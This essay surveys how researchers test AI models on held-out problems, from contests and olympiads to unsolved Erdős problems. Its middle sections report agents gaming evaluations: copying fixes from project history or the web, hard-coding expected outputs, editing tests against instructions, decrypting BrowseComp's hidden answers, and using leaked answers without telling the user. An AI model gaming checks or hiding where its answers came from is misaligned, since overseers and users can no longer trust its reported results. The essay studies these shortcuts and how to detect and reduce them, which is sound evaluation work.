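GPT-4's success rate was fairly steady for problems released over the decade before the cut-off, then dropped sharply at all three difficulty levels for problems released after it. A slow rise in difficulty wouldn't cause a sudden drop at that date. GPT-4 still solved a fifth of the easy new problems in five attempts, so it had some ability to solve problems it hadn't seen, but most of its success on the older ones seems to have depended on having seen them.

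When it failed a newer problem, it was rarely close to a correct solution. Its most common error was failing the judge's first test, which usually contains the example printed in the problem statement. This error became more common for problems released from 2021 onwards.

In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues treated the cut-off as a natural experiment, an event that happens to divide cases into groups as an experimenter would. They counted how often each Codeforces problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. A model that relies on stored solutions should do better on problems that appear often on GitHub, but only if those problems were published before its cut-off.

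GPT-4's results fitted this prediction. For older problems, its odds of passing a test rose by 4.5 per cent with each step up a logarithmic scale of how often the problem appeared on GitHub. For newer problems, the researchers found no such relationship. If widely copied problems were simply easier, GPT-4 should have done better on the widely copied newer ones too.

They also used Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program, but the models had to give the answer directly. For older puzzles, each step up the scale raised GPT-4's odds of success by 47.8 per cent, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into about 60 per cent. No model solved any of the 73 puzzles released after September 2021. That fits the idea that GPT-4 had stored answers to the older ones. But because there were no successes after the cut-off, Project Euler can't show whether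 popularity stopped mattering then.

### Later models in new contests

GPT-4's results are now out of date. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI simulated Codeforces contests from December 2023 and 2024, choosing dates after its models' training data ended. GPT-4o rated in the 11th percentile of human competitors, the reasoning model o1 in the 89th, and its successor o3 in the 99.8th. If OpenAI's dates are right, stored solutions to those problems can't explain the improvement.

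A live contest depends less on the dates, because the system has to answer before anyone has published a solution. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the school contest whose marking scheme Forišek described. It scored 213 out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile. A year later OpenAI's system reached the 98th percentile, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. The AtCoder contest in that headline took place in 2026.

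University teams compete in the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where a program earns credit only if it passes every hidden test. An advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems in the 2025 finals, under the organisers' supervision (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI's system solved all 12 in the five hours allowed to the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. GPT-5 solved 11 and an experimental model solved the last. OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access, so they couldn't have looked anything up (Willison, 2025).

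Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad must write proofs, so they have little chance of succeeding by a lucky guess. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 in 2025, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. In 2026, RedNote's dots-note-3.0 scored 42. Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei's model also got full marks. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks.

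The 2026 mathematics results were slightly less protected from leaked solutions than results from a live contest. The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Students could therefore already have been discussing solutions, which would matter mainly if a system could search the web while it worked.

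### Outscoring the informatics champion

The 2026 informatics olympiad took place in Tashkent in August. A team at the chip company NVIDIA ran its own system during the contest, before the problems became public. The system was not an official entrant, but it had the same time limit, internet ban and allowance of 50 submissions per problem as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600 (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). The human champion, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026).

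The system worked on each problem in five rounds:

1. In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote up to 200 programs.
2. Software grouped similar programs together and submitted one from each of ten groups.
3. The judge returned a score for each part of the problem.
4. The model received those scores and three of its earlier programs, and used them to write the next batch.
5. In the last round it wrote 1,000 programs. The system ran them on test inputs that the model had helped to create, and submitted the ten that ranked highest.

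The judge's replies contained only scores, and the hidden tests were far too numerous for the system to build a lookup table of answers from 50 submissions. It had to write programs that worked on inputs it had never seen. It used up to 760 NVIDIA processors, so Ficek and colleagues don't describe the contest as a comparison on equal resources.

After the olympiad, they ran a more standard version of the system five times on the same problems. Its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72. The lowest score would have placed it just behind Xu.

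### A new set to match an old one

Contests happen on fixed dates and contain few problems. In 2024 the company Scale AI instead commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new school maths problems modelled on the public benchmark GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from language models. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps in a solution, the size of the answers and how well people did on them. They also showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and asked which was the odd one out. People picked the new problem about 22 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

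The largest drop from the old set to the new was about 8 percentage points. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Both sets have more than a thousand problems, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 8 points.

The researchers then checked whether the models with the largest gaps also gave the old questions unusually high probabilities, as a model trained on them would. They tended to, but the probabilities accounted for only about a third of the variation in how the models ranked by gap. A model may have trained on problems very similar to those in GSM8K without memorising GSM8K's wording, or its developers may have picked the version that scored best on GSM8K. Either could lower its score on new problems relative to old ones.

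Exposure also doesn't explain most of a high score when the gap is 8 points. A model that gets 76 per cent on the old problems and 68 per cent on the new ones can solve most problems of this kind without having seen them.

### Tests that keep adding questions

A matched set stops being new once developers train on it. LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues started in 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records the date of each. A researcher can score a model only on problems released after the model's training cut-off, and can also plot its success by month to look for a drop like GPT-4's. LiveCodeBench Pro applies the same idea to harder problems from major contests.

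MathArena, run by researchers at ETH Zurich, does something similar for mathematics. It tests models on new competitions soon after they take place, makes several attempts at each problem and averages the results. It also warns readers when a model came out after the competition, since the problems might be in the model's training data. When a competition requires proofs, people have to mark the answers, which takes longer and allows more disagreement.

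Recent models do well on LiveCodeBench Pro. In tests by Ficek and colleagues that allowed one attempt at each problem, the open models GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 83.8 per cent and 78.2 per cent. The group's own large model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, scored 74.5 per cent.

A problem's publication date ensures that it is new only to models with an earlier training cut-off. LiveCodeBench Pro appeared in 2025, and a model trained in 2026 may have seen its early problems. Ficek and colleagues removed the benchmark's problems and their duplicates from the extra data they used to train their models. But they started with models already trained on a great deal of text, and used solutions written by another existing model, so filtering the extra data couldn't remove anything those models had already stored.

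### Fifty unpublished physics problems

For the test in *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, on topics from fluid flow to black holes. They asked for problems with answers that nobody could look up or easily guess. A world expert would typically solve one in a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring field would need much longer. Each problem already had a solution known to its contributor, unlike the open research problems that AI systems have also solved.

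The researchers tested five systems, each made up of a model and software that let the model write and run code. Each system attempted the problems once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
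| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they checked with the contributors who wrote the problems, they found that the contributors' solutions contained mistakes and Astra's answers were right, so Astra could hardly have retrieved those answers from the contributors.

Web search made only a small difference, which suggests that the models had stored much of the physics literature. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialised papers, and one uses notation that a person couldn't understand without reading the paper it comes from. Models without web access still solved such problems. They could have derived some of the formulas, but they must have remembered what the notation meant.

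A typical solution therefore combined recall with calculation. One problem was to calculate the Page time of a black hole-like object in four-dimensional spacetime, which is roughly when the information that fell in starts to come out. A published paper covers the five-dimensional version. Solving the new problem means adapting the paper's equations, solving them numerically and taking care near points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. With web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the answer wrong, while Astra and Opus adapted them successfully.

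Opus made a similar mistake on another problem, which specified different starting data from those in a related paper. It used the paper's data when it could search the web, and the right data when it could not. So access to a stored answer, or something close to one, can lower a score as well as raise it.

### New questions that resemble old ones

Many contributors to *TheoPhysEval* made a problem by changing something in a calculation they had recently published. The answer was new, but a system that had learned the paper's contents already had most of the method. Chandra and colleagues compare these problems to exercises a supervisor might give a new graduate student. High scores on them are good evidence that a system can carry out and adapt known methods, but weaker evidence that it can invent new ones.

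Contest problems have the same limitation, since setters work within a tradition and contestants practise on past papers. Ficek and colleagues trained a small model on solutions to 22,000 old problems, many of them from two decades of competitions, leaving out the contests they planned to test it on.

| Test | Before training on old problems | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 informatics olympiad | 21.7% | 46.7% |
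| 2025 collegiate finals | 16.9% | 47.3% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 17.6% | 70.7% |

Practice on old problems greatly improved the model's performance on new ones, which is generalisation. The improvement doesn't show how far the model could go beyond familiar techniques. Researchers could test this by sorting the new problems by how closely each resembles anything in the training data, then comparing the scores. Outsiders can't do this if the training data are secret.

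Contest setters sometimes reuse a known puzzle without realising it, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee that a question is new.

### Did the questions get harder?

As with altered questions, a lower score on newer questions may only mean that they are harder. The informatics olympiad gives gold medals to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, and the score needed for gold fell from 438.3 points in 2025 to 361.12 in 2026. Unless the contestants were much weaker in 2026, the problems were harder, and a system of unchanged ability would probably have scored lower too.

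NVIDIA's large model scored 502.0 on the 2025 problems, which were public by then, and its successor scored 535.4 on the new ones. A system that relied on having seen the problems would be expected to score lower on the new ones. But the comparison is rough, because the team had changed the model's training and the way it chose its submissions, and had used the 2025 problems to decide on those changes.

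Difficulty ratings only partly show whether newer problems are harder. Codeforces bases a problem's rating on how contestants performed, so if contestants improve over the years, a newer problem will be harder than an older one with the same rating. Roberts and colleagues found no significant change in difficulty ratings or topics between problems from before and after GPT-4's cut-off. After the cut-off, however, the models passed hidden tests more often than the examples printed with the problems, although the hidden tests are supposed to be harder. The researchers suspect that these hidden tests were easier than the printed examples because their inputs were shorter, with a median of 27 characters against 38. Before the cut-off, the medians were 21 for hidden tests and 18 for printed examples, so by this rough measure both kinds of test had become harder.

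Comparing a model with people who took the same test avoids much of this problem, because a percentile among contestants adjusts for how hard the test was that year, as long as the contestants are about as good as in other years.

### When do the training data end?

Companies announce a single cut-off date, but training usually has several stages, and the later ones may use newer examples. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its September 2021 cut-off. Roberts and colleagues suspect the same of GPT-3.5 Turbo, because they found a weak relationship between how often a problem appeared on GitHub and whether the model solved it, even for Codeforces problems published after the cut-off.

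Such leaks would raise the model's scores on the newer problems and shrink the drop at the cut-off, so they can't explain why GPT-4's scores fell so far. They matter more when a model does well on supposedly new problems, because the researcher then has to show that the problems were new.

A company can search its own training data for test questions, as OpenAI did before testing o3 on the 2024 olympiad's problems. The model scored 395.64 points, above the gold threshold of about 360. But OpenAI ran the test after the contest, using a version trained on more recent data, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's search and its dates. They can be more confident that a model hasn't seen a question if the question first appeared after the model's release and the company hasn't updated the model since. The same is true of NVIDIA's live run, because the model was finished before the problems were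 public.

### Sending private questions to a company

Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers, which gives the company a copy. The company may promise not to train on what customers send, but the tester can't verify that it doesn't. Withholding the answers gives limited protection, since the company could pay experts to solve the questions or have a stronger model do it.

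The first test of a company's models on a private set is the least likely to be contaminated, because a later model from the same company might have learned from that test. Researchers can keep the questions private by running open models on their own computers, but most of the strongest models are not open.

Questions can also leak before the test begins. Some of the physicists who contributed problems to *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to help solve them, and Chandra and colleagues accept that they can't rule out leakage. One solution appeared in print after the experiments. The researchers have since published all 50 problems, so a high score from a future model will be weaker evidence of problem-solving than Astra's.

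Outsiders also can't check a private test for faults the way engineers checked SWE-bench Verified. Even the specialists' solutions in *TheoPhysEval* contained errors, and only a model's correct answers exposed them. Roberts and colleagues warn that private tests are expensive to maintain and lead separate groups to duplicate each other's work. They prefer public tests that release new questions in stages.

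### How much 30 questions can show

New questions are scarce. An olympiad has six problems, the collegiate finals had 12, and a year of the American competition AIME has 30. A model's score on so few questions can differ a good deal from the score it would get on many more like them.

Suppose a model gets 24 of 30 questions right, or 80 per cent. The usual measure of chance variation is the standard error,

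√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share it got right and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points. The table gives the range of long-run scores that would be reasonably compatible with 80 per cent, using Wilson's method, which captures the true value about 95 per cent of the time.

| Number of questions | Score | Compatible long-run scores |
|---|---|---|
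| 30 | 80% | 63–90% |
| 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| 300 | 80% | 75–84% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 77–82% |

Comparing an old test with a new one is harder still, because both scores vary by chance. If a model gets 27 of last year's 30 questions right and 22 of this year's 30, its score has dropped by almost 17 percentage points. A model that was equally good at both sets would show a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 18 per cent of the time, so the drop alone is weak evidence of memorisation.

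Asking the same 30 questions repeatedly averages out the model's inconsistency, which is worth doing, but the result still depends on which 30 questions the setters happened to write. If a model always solves 24 of them and always fails the other six, the researcher learns no more from a hundred attempts than from one.

Astra's 49 out of 50 is compatible with a long-run score anywhere from about 90 per cent to just under 100 per cent. The three problems it solved only with web search are too few to show that searching helped. If search made no difference and three results changed by chance, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. These calculations treat the 50 problems as a random sample, but the researchers invited specialists they knew and accepted only problems with answers a program could check.

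A contest supplies far too few questions to detect a modest exposure effect. A researcher would need about 1,100 questions in each set to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop in accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent. GSM1k is about that size, but AIME would need more than 36 years to produce 1,100 problems.

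## How can a system fetch or hard-code an answer during the test?

Even if a question is missing from a model's training data, the model may be able to find the answer during the test. Many AI systems now work as agents, which can search the web, open files and run commands before they answer. An agent may come across the answer on a web page or in a file that came with the task. If it has to write a program and can see the tests, it can write the expected outputs into the program, as in the Roman-numeral entry on Cody.

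### Finding the exam online

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent's web search returns a test question together with its answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, looked for it in three agents from the search company Perplexity. They counted how often the agents' sources included a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. The agents found a copy for about 3.4 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions written by experts, and for 1 to 4 per cent of those in two other tests. In one case, an agent worked out a wrong answer, then replaced it with the one in the copy.

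To check whether questions with copies online were simply easier, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 per cent. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the copies on Hugging Face added only about half a point to the score on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam. But other sites have copies too. When the agents could read only pages published before the benchmark, their scores on the exam also fell, which suggests that later pages had helped them.

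Medical exam questions are easier to find because students discuss them on revision sites and forums. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent on six sets of medical questions. Another model checked whether the pages the agent read contained both the question and the answer.

| Benchmark | Questions whose answers the agent found | Score without web search | Score with web search |
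|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 72% | 87% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 7.7% | 92% | 95% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 73% | 76% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 89% | 91% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 2.0% | 15% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 28% | 41% |

Web search helped the agent a great deal even on MedXpertQA, where it rarely found the exam's own answers. On MedMCQA, it got 95 per cent of the 507 leaked questions right. Without searching, it got 72 per cent of the whole benchmark right. If it would have done equally well on the leaked questions without searching, the leaks account for at most 5 of the 15 points it gained from web search.

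Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the gap between the agent's overall score and its score on questions whose search results included no sites that host benchmarks or exams. But the agent found the answers to only 3 of the 149 questions, and this can't have added more than about 2 points to its score. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the questions.

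Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. These pages made little difference to its score, which was 99 per cent with web search and 97 per cent without.

When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model read every transcript, according to its *System Card* (2026). If the agent retrieved an answer from such a source anyway, Anthropic marked it wrong. This may slightly understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those questions unaided.

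### The fix in the project's own history

Programmers usually record changes to a project with a tool called Git, and a copy of the project normally includes the whole record. For a time, the copies in SWE-bench included changes made after the bug report, so an agent could read the fix without going online. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models also took fixes from project histories and from leftover copies of the finished code. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that agents could get answers from leaked history, web lookup or both in all four of the agent benchmarks it used.

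In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works on the coding tool Cursor, measured how often this happens. (Reward hacking means earning a reward or a pass without doing the intended task.) Jain had a model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. Opus found the fix on the web in 57 per cent of the attempts and in the project's history in 9 per cent. In 63 per cent of the attempts that passed, Opus had retrieved the fix.

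Jain then removed the history and blocked the internet, apart from downloads of standard software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. It would have fallen by about 55 points if the model had needed every fix it retrieved, so the model could evidently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the fix. Dan and colleagues found a similar share, two-thirds, when they blocked GitHub. Some of the 14-point drop may also have come from losing access to online documentation, which a programmer could legitimately use.

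Cursor has an interest in this result because it promotes its own private benchmark. But the finding is more credible because the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell the most, from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

Fetching can also exaggerate progress from one model to the next. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 when both had open access. With the history removed and the internet restricted, the lead shrank to 6.0 points, because Opus 4.8's score fell by 9.1 points while Opus 4.6's barely changed.

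### Closing off the answers

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes two precautions the research group takes when it runs that benchmark on its own computers. It gives the model no network access, so the model can't look up the fix online. It also deletes all project history from after the original problem report, because that history contains the human solution. It keeps the earlier history, which a programmer who had just received the report would also have.

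Dan and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 with network access on their corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. It contacted sites that host code in 32 of 642 attempts (5 per cent), and in 25 it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. Jain found a far higher rate for Opus 4.8, 57 per cent, but the models and the tests differed. Instructions also matter, since Jain saw more attempts to fetch answers after telling a model to keep working without stopping.

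Dan and colleagues also take only the agent's changes to the code, apply them to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there. Otherwise an agent can pass by altering the software around the program instead of the program itself. Some agents did this when they couldn't download a component they wanted.

Fetching during training is a separate problem, because rewarding a fetched answer encourages the model to fetch more. Anthropic used a model to look for this in Mythos 5.1's training on coding tasks, and found that about 0.06 per cent of attempts earned a reward by cheating, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 per cent for earlier Claude models. Models tried to cheat much more often than they were rewarded for it. On the tasks that recent models shared, the checking model flagged 20 to 28 per cent of each model's attempts.

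Some researchers deliberately leave an answer within the agent's reach. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a solution and test files in 89 tasks and records whether the agent opens them. The count is a lower bound on shortcut use, since the agent may find other shortcuts. Anthropic uses tasks whose files already contain the fix and checks whether the model mentions where its answer came from. In 70.1 per cent of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user. A user who only wants working code may be glad to have the fix, but would probably still want to know that the model had copied it.

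### When looking things up is the job

Whether fetching is cheating depends on what the test is for. A medical agent that reads a journal article before answering is doing what a doctor would do, while one that finds the exam's answer key is not. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, the questions in PubMedQA, another benchmark, come from research articles on PubMed, a database of medical research. Valyu Deep Research, an agent that appears to search sources such as PubMed, found the answers to 78 per cent of the questions it tried, which would be a success for someone with a medical question.

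BrowseComp tests whether agents can search the web for facts that are hard to find, but they can cheat by finding the benchmark's own answers. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026), a summary of a report by Anthropic, describes how Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the hidden answers. The rate of such unconventional solutions was 0.24 per cent when one agent worked alone and 0.87 per cent when several worked together.

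A model can also shortcut a search test by remembering the answer. Nine models scored between 11 and 44.5 per cent on BrowseComp without tools, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. On the new questions in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), all nine scored below 2 per cent without tools. With tools, they scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. The article attributes the drop to the loss of remembered answers rather than to harder questions.

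### Tests that a correct program must fail

A coding agent that can see its tests can hard-code the expected outputs without finding anything online. Taucher (2025) quotes a document in which Anthropic distinguishes hard-coding from special-casing, which means writing a solution that isn't general enough. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to do both.

It is hard to measure how often this happens, since a program with stored outputs passes the visible tests just as a correct one does. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) addresses this by changing the tests so that a correct program fails. One task asks for a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, two multiples of 3 qualify, 12 and 18, but the required answer in the altered test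 is 3. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description if it conflicts with the tests, so a program that passes must have taken a shortcut.

The researchers altered tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems. They changed a single expected output in one version and added a test that contradicted an existing one in the other. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench tasks when a single output was changed. It passed 54 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks when the tests contradicted each other.

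The models used several kinds of shortcut to get these passes. When the researchers changed a single output in the SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote code to recognise the altered test and return the output it required, while Claude models mostly edited the test, although the instructions forbade this.

The rates measure how often models cheat when they can't pass by writing a correct program, not how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, where they usually can. OpenAI's audits found many faulty tests in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, so a benchmark can easily create this situation by accident.

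### What reduced the shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues found that clearer instructions helped, especially on short problems. The strictest instructions told the agent to look for errors in the tests, and to stop and explain any it found instead of working around them. In another experiment, the agent could end the task by asking a person to step in. The table gives results for contradictory tests.

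| Change | Model and tasks | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | o3, LiveCodeBench | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to ask for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The option to ask for a person had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Unlike these changes, letting agents try again after a failed test raised the pass rate on impossible SWE-bench tasks, from 33 to 38 per cent averaged over all the models. It also raised the rate on ordinary tasks from 80 to 83 per cent.

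Newer models still take such shortcuts. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports cheating rates of 45.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview on a different set of impossible coding problems. Telling the models not to cheat reduced these rates to 37.5 and 20.0 per cent respectively.

### Hidden tests

Hiding the tests reduced passes on the impossible SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, since an agent can't hard-code an output it has never seen. It also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, where the tests help them find their mistakes. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on ordinary tasks, but they could still hard-code the outputs.

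*SpecBench* (2026) gives agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel, with one set of tests they can see and another they can't. A program that passes 95 per cent of the visible tests and 60 per cent of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points, which *SpecBench* counts as reward hacking. That seems too harsh on some programs, because an honest programmer may also overlook a case that the visible tests don't cover.

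The system being tested must also have no access to the hidden tests. One agent in Jain's audit obtained the hidden tests for its task and hard-coded the expected error message into its program.

### How many random inputs catch a table?

A tester can draw inputs at random when the program runs instead of keeping a list of hidden tests. If a program is right on a share s of all legal inputs, its chance of passing n random tests is sⁿ. The Roman-numeral entry is right on 6 of 4,000 inputs, so it passes one random test 0.15 per cent of the time. It passes two about once in 444,000 tries, and three about once in 300 million.

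Other faulty programs for the same task are harder to catch.

| Program | Inputs it gets wrong | Random inputs needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Table of 6 answers | 3,994 | 1 |
| Table of 2,000 answers | 2,000 | 5 |
| Program that writes a final 9 as VIIII | 400 | 29 |
| Correct method with one wrong answer written in | 1 | about 12,000 |

The last program resembles one that passes an impossible test by treating a single input differently. Running all 4,000 inputs would be better than drawing 12,000 at random, but most real programs accept far too many inputs to test them all. Random tests therefore reliably expose a program that consists of stored answers, but often miss a single stored answer in a program that otherwise works.

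The judge should also use new inputs each time. If the judge shows the agent which inputs failed and then reuses them, the agent can add them to its table.

### Where the right answers come from

A tester who uses random inputs needs the right output for each one, and usually gets it from a reference program that already solves the task. ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks in Anthropic's *System Card*, uses this method. An agent receives the documentation and a finished program that it can run but not read, and has to write code that behaves the same way. The benchmark compares the two programs on more than 247,000 generated tests, and Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 per cent of those that Anthropic used.

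The reference program can be unreliable. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because their reference programs failed more than a tenth of their own tests. For the other tasks, it counted only the tests that the reference program passed.

A tester can also alter existing tests. Some tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) rely on official test collections that anyone can download, so an agent could copy the expected outputs into its program. The benchmark therefore adds modified versions of these tests. For Ethereum, a system for digital money and contracts, it changes details such as account balances, which changes the correct results. In tasks that ask for faster code, it also removes existing versions of the code it will score, so that the agent can't use them instead of writing its own.

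### Reading the code

Someone reading the code can find a single stored answer that 12,000 random inputs might miss, because some line has to treat the input with that answer differently. That line is usually easy to see in a short program. It is harder to identify in a change that affects several files, where an unusual condition may have a good reason.

Language models can do some of this reading. Zhong and colleagues gave models the successful shortcuts from their impossible tasks, and the models detected 86 to 89 per cent of those from LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 per cent of those from SWE-bench.

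## Can retrieval explain answers to problems nobody had solved?

If nobody has written down the answer to a problem, an agent can't look it up or have seen it in training data. Unsolved problems are therefore the strictest held-out questions. But someone has to check that a problem really is unsolved, and in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced a breakthrough without checking.

### Ten Erdős problems

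Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems in his papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, reported that GPT-5 had found a solution to problem 339, which the site listed as open, in a paper published 20 years earlier. Two mathematicians, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, then ran thousands of GPT-5 queries. Sellke announced that they had "found solutions" to ten problems listed as open and partial results on eleven more.

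Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, described this as GPT-5 finding solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post. Bubeck accepted that all the solutions came from the literature, and added that searching it is hard.

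GPT-5 had retrieved all ten answers. That was useful to Bloom, but it is no evidence that GPT-5 could have solved the problems.

Researchers at Google met the same difficulty when they tried an AI model on 700 of the problems marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that they settled or partly settled 13. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. For three of those eight, the model had written a solution before the researchers found the earlier one. It may have worked these out or partly retrieved them from its training data, and Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism". They conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

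AI systems also solved some Erdős problems that nobody had solved before. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 728, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA who kept track of such results, judged that the systems had done it more or less on their own, after some feedback on a first attempt. Nobody found the result in the literature, although people found similar results with similar proofs.

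In May, an OpenAI model resolved a better-known problem. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. The model disproved the conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, suggested at the time that such successes might be rare, because this one was a counterexample and used mathematics that was already known. By September he had withdrawn the suggestion. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) wrote that OpenAI had solved ten more problems in August and then one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

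### The case for retrieval

The sceptical view gets its best-known name from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how often they occur together and without reference to meaning. Many people now use "stochastic parrot" for the cruder idea that a model can only repeat its training data. When Aaronson (2026) titled a post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, many readers missed the irony and accused him of demeaning the models.

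The original claim is harder to refute than the crude one because stitching can produce sequences that nobody has written before. Proof-checking software also works on form alone, since it tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, without understanding what a prime number is. A system could therefore find a correct proof without understanding its meaning in Bender and colleagues' sense, so no proof can settle their argument about meaning.

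Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group disguised planning problems to test whether models relied on familiar names, argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that models perform "universal approximate retrieval". By this he means that they return something close to stored material that fits the prompt, with no guarantee that it is right. His group recommends pairing the model with a checker that finds the faults in each proposed plan, so that the model can try again. On this view, the final plan can be trusted because of the checker.

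In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet separates skill from intelligence. He points out that a developer can give a system any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A complete table of answers does this for the 24 Game. Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge and experience it starts with. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 did well on his test of unfamiliar puzzles, he credited it with an ability to adapt that earlier GPT models had lacked.

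Together, these positions offer a serious explanation of how AI could solve open problems by something close to retrieval. A model has absorbed most of what mathematicians have published. It proposes familiar steps in new combinations, software rejects the failures, and a company announces the successes. The problems solved this way are those where the necessary ideas were already in print but nobody had found the time or the luck to combine them.

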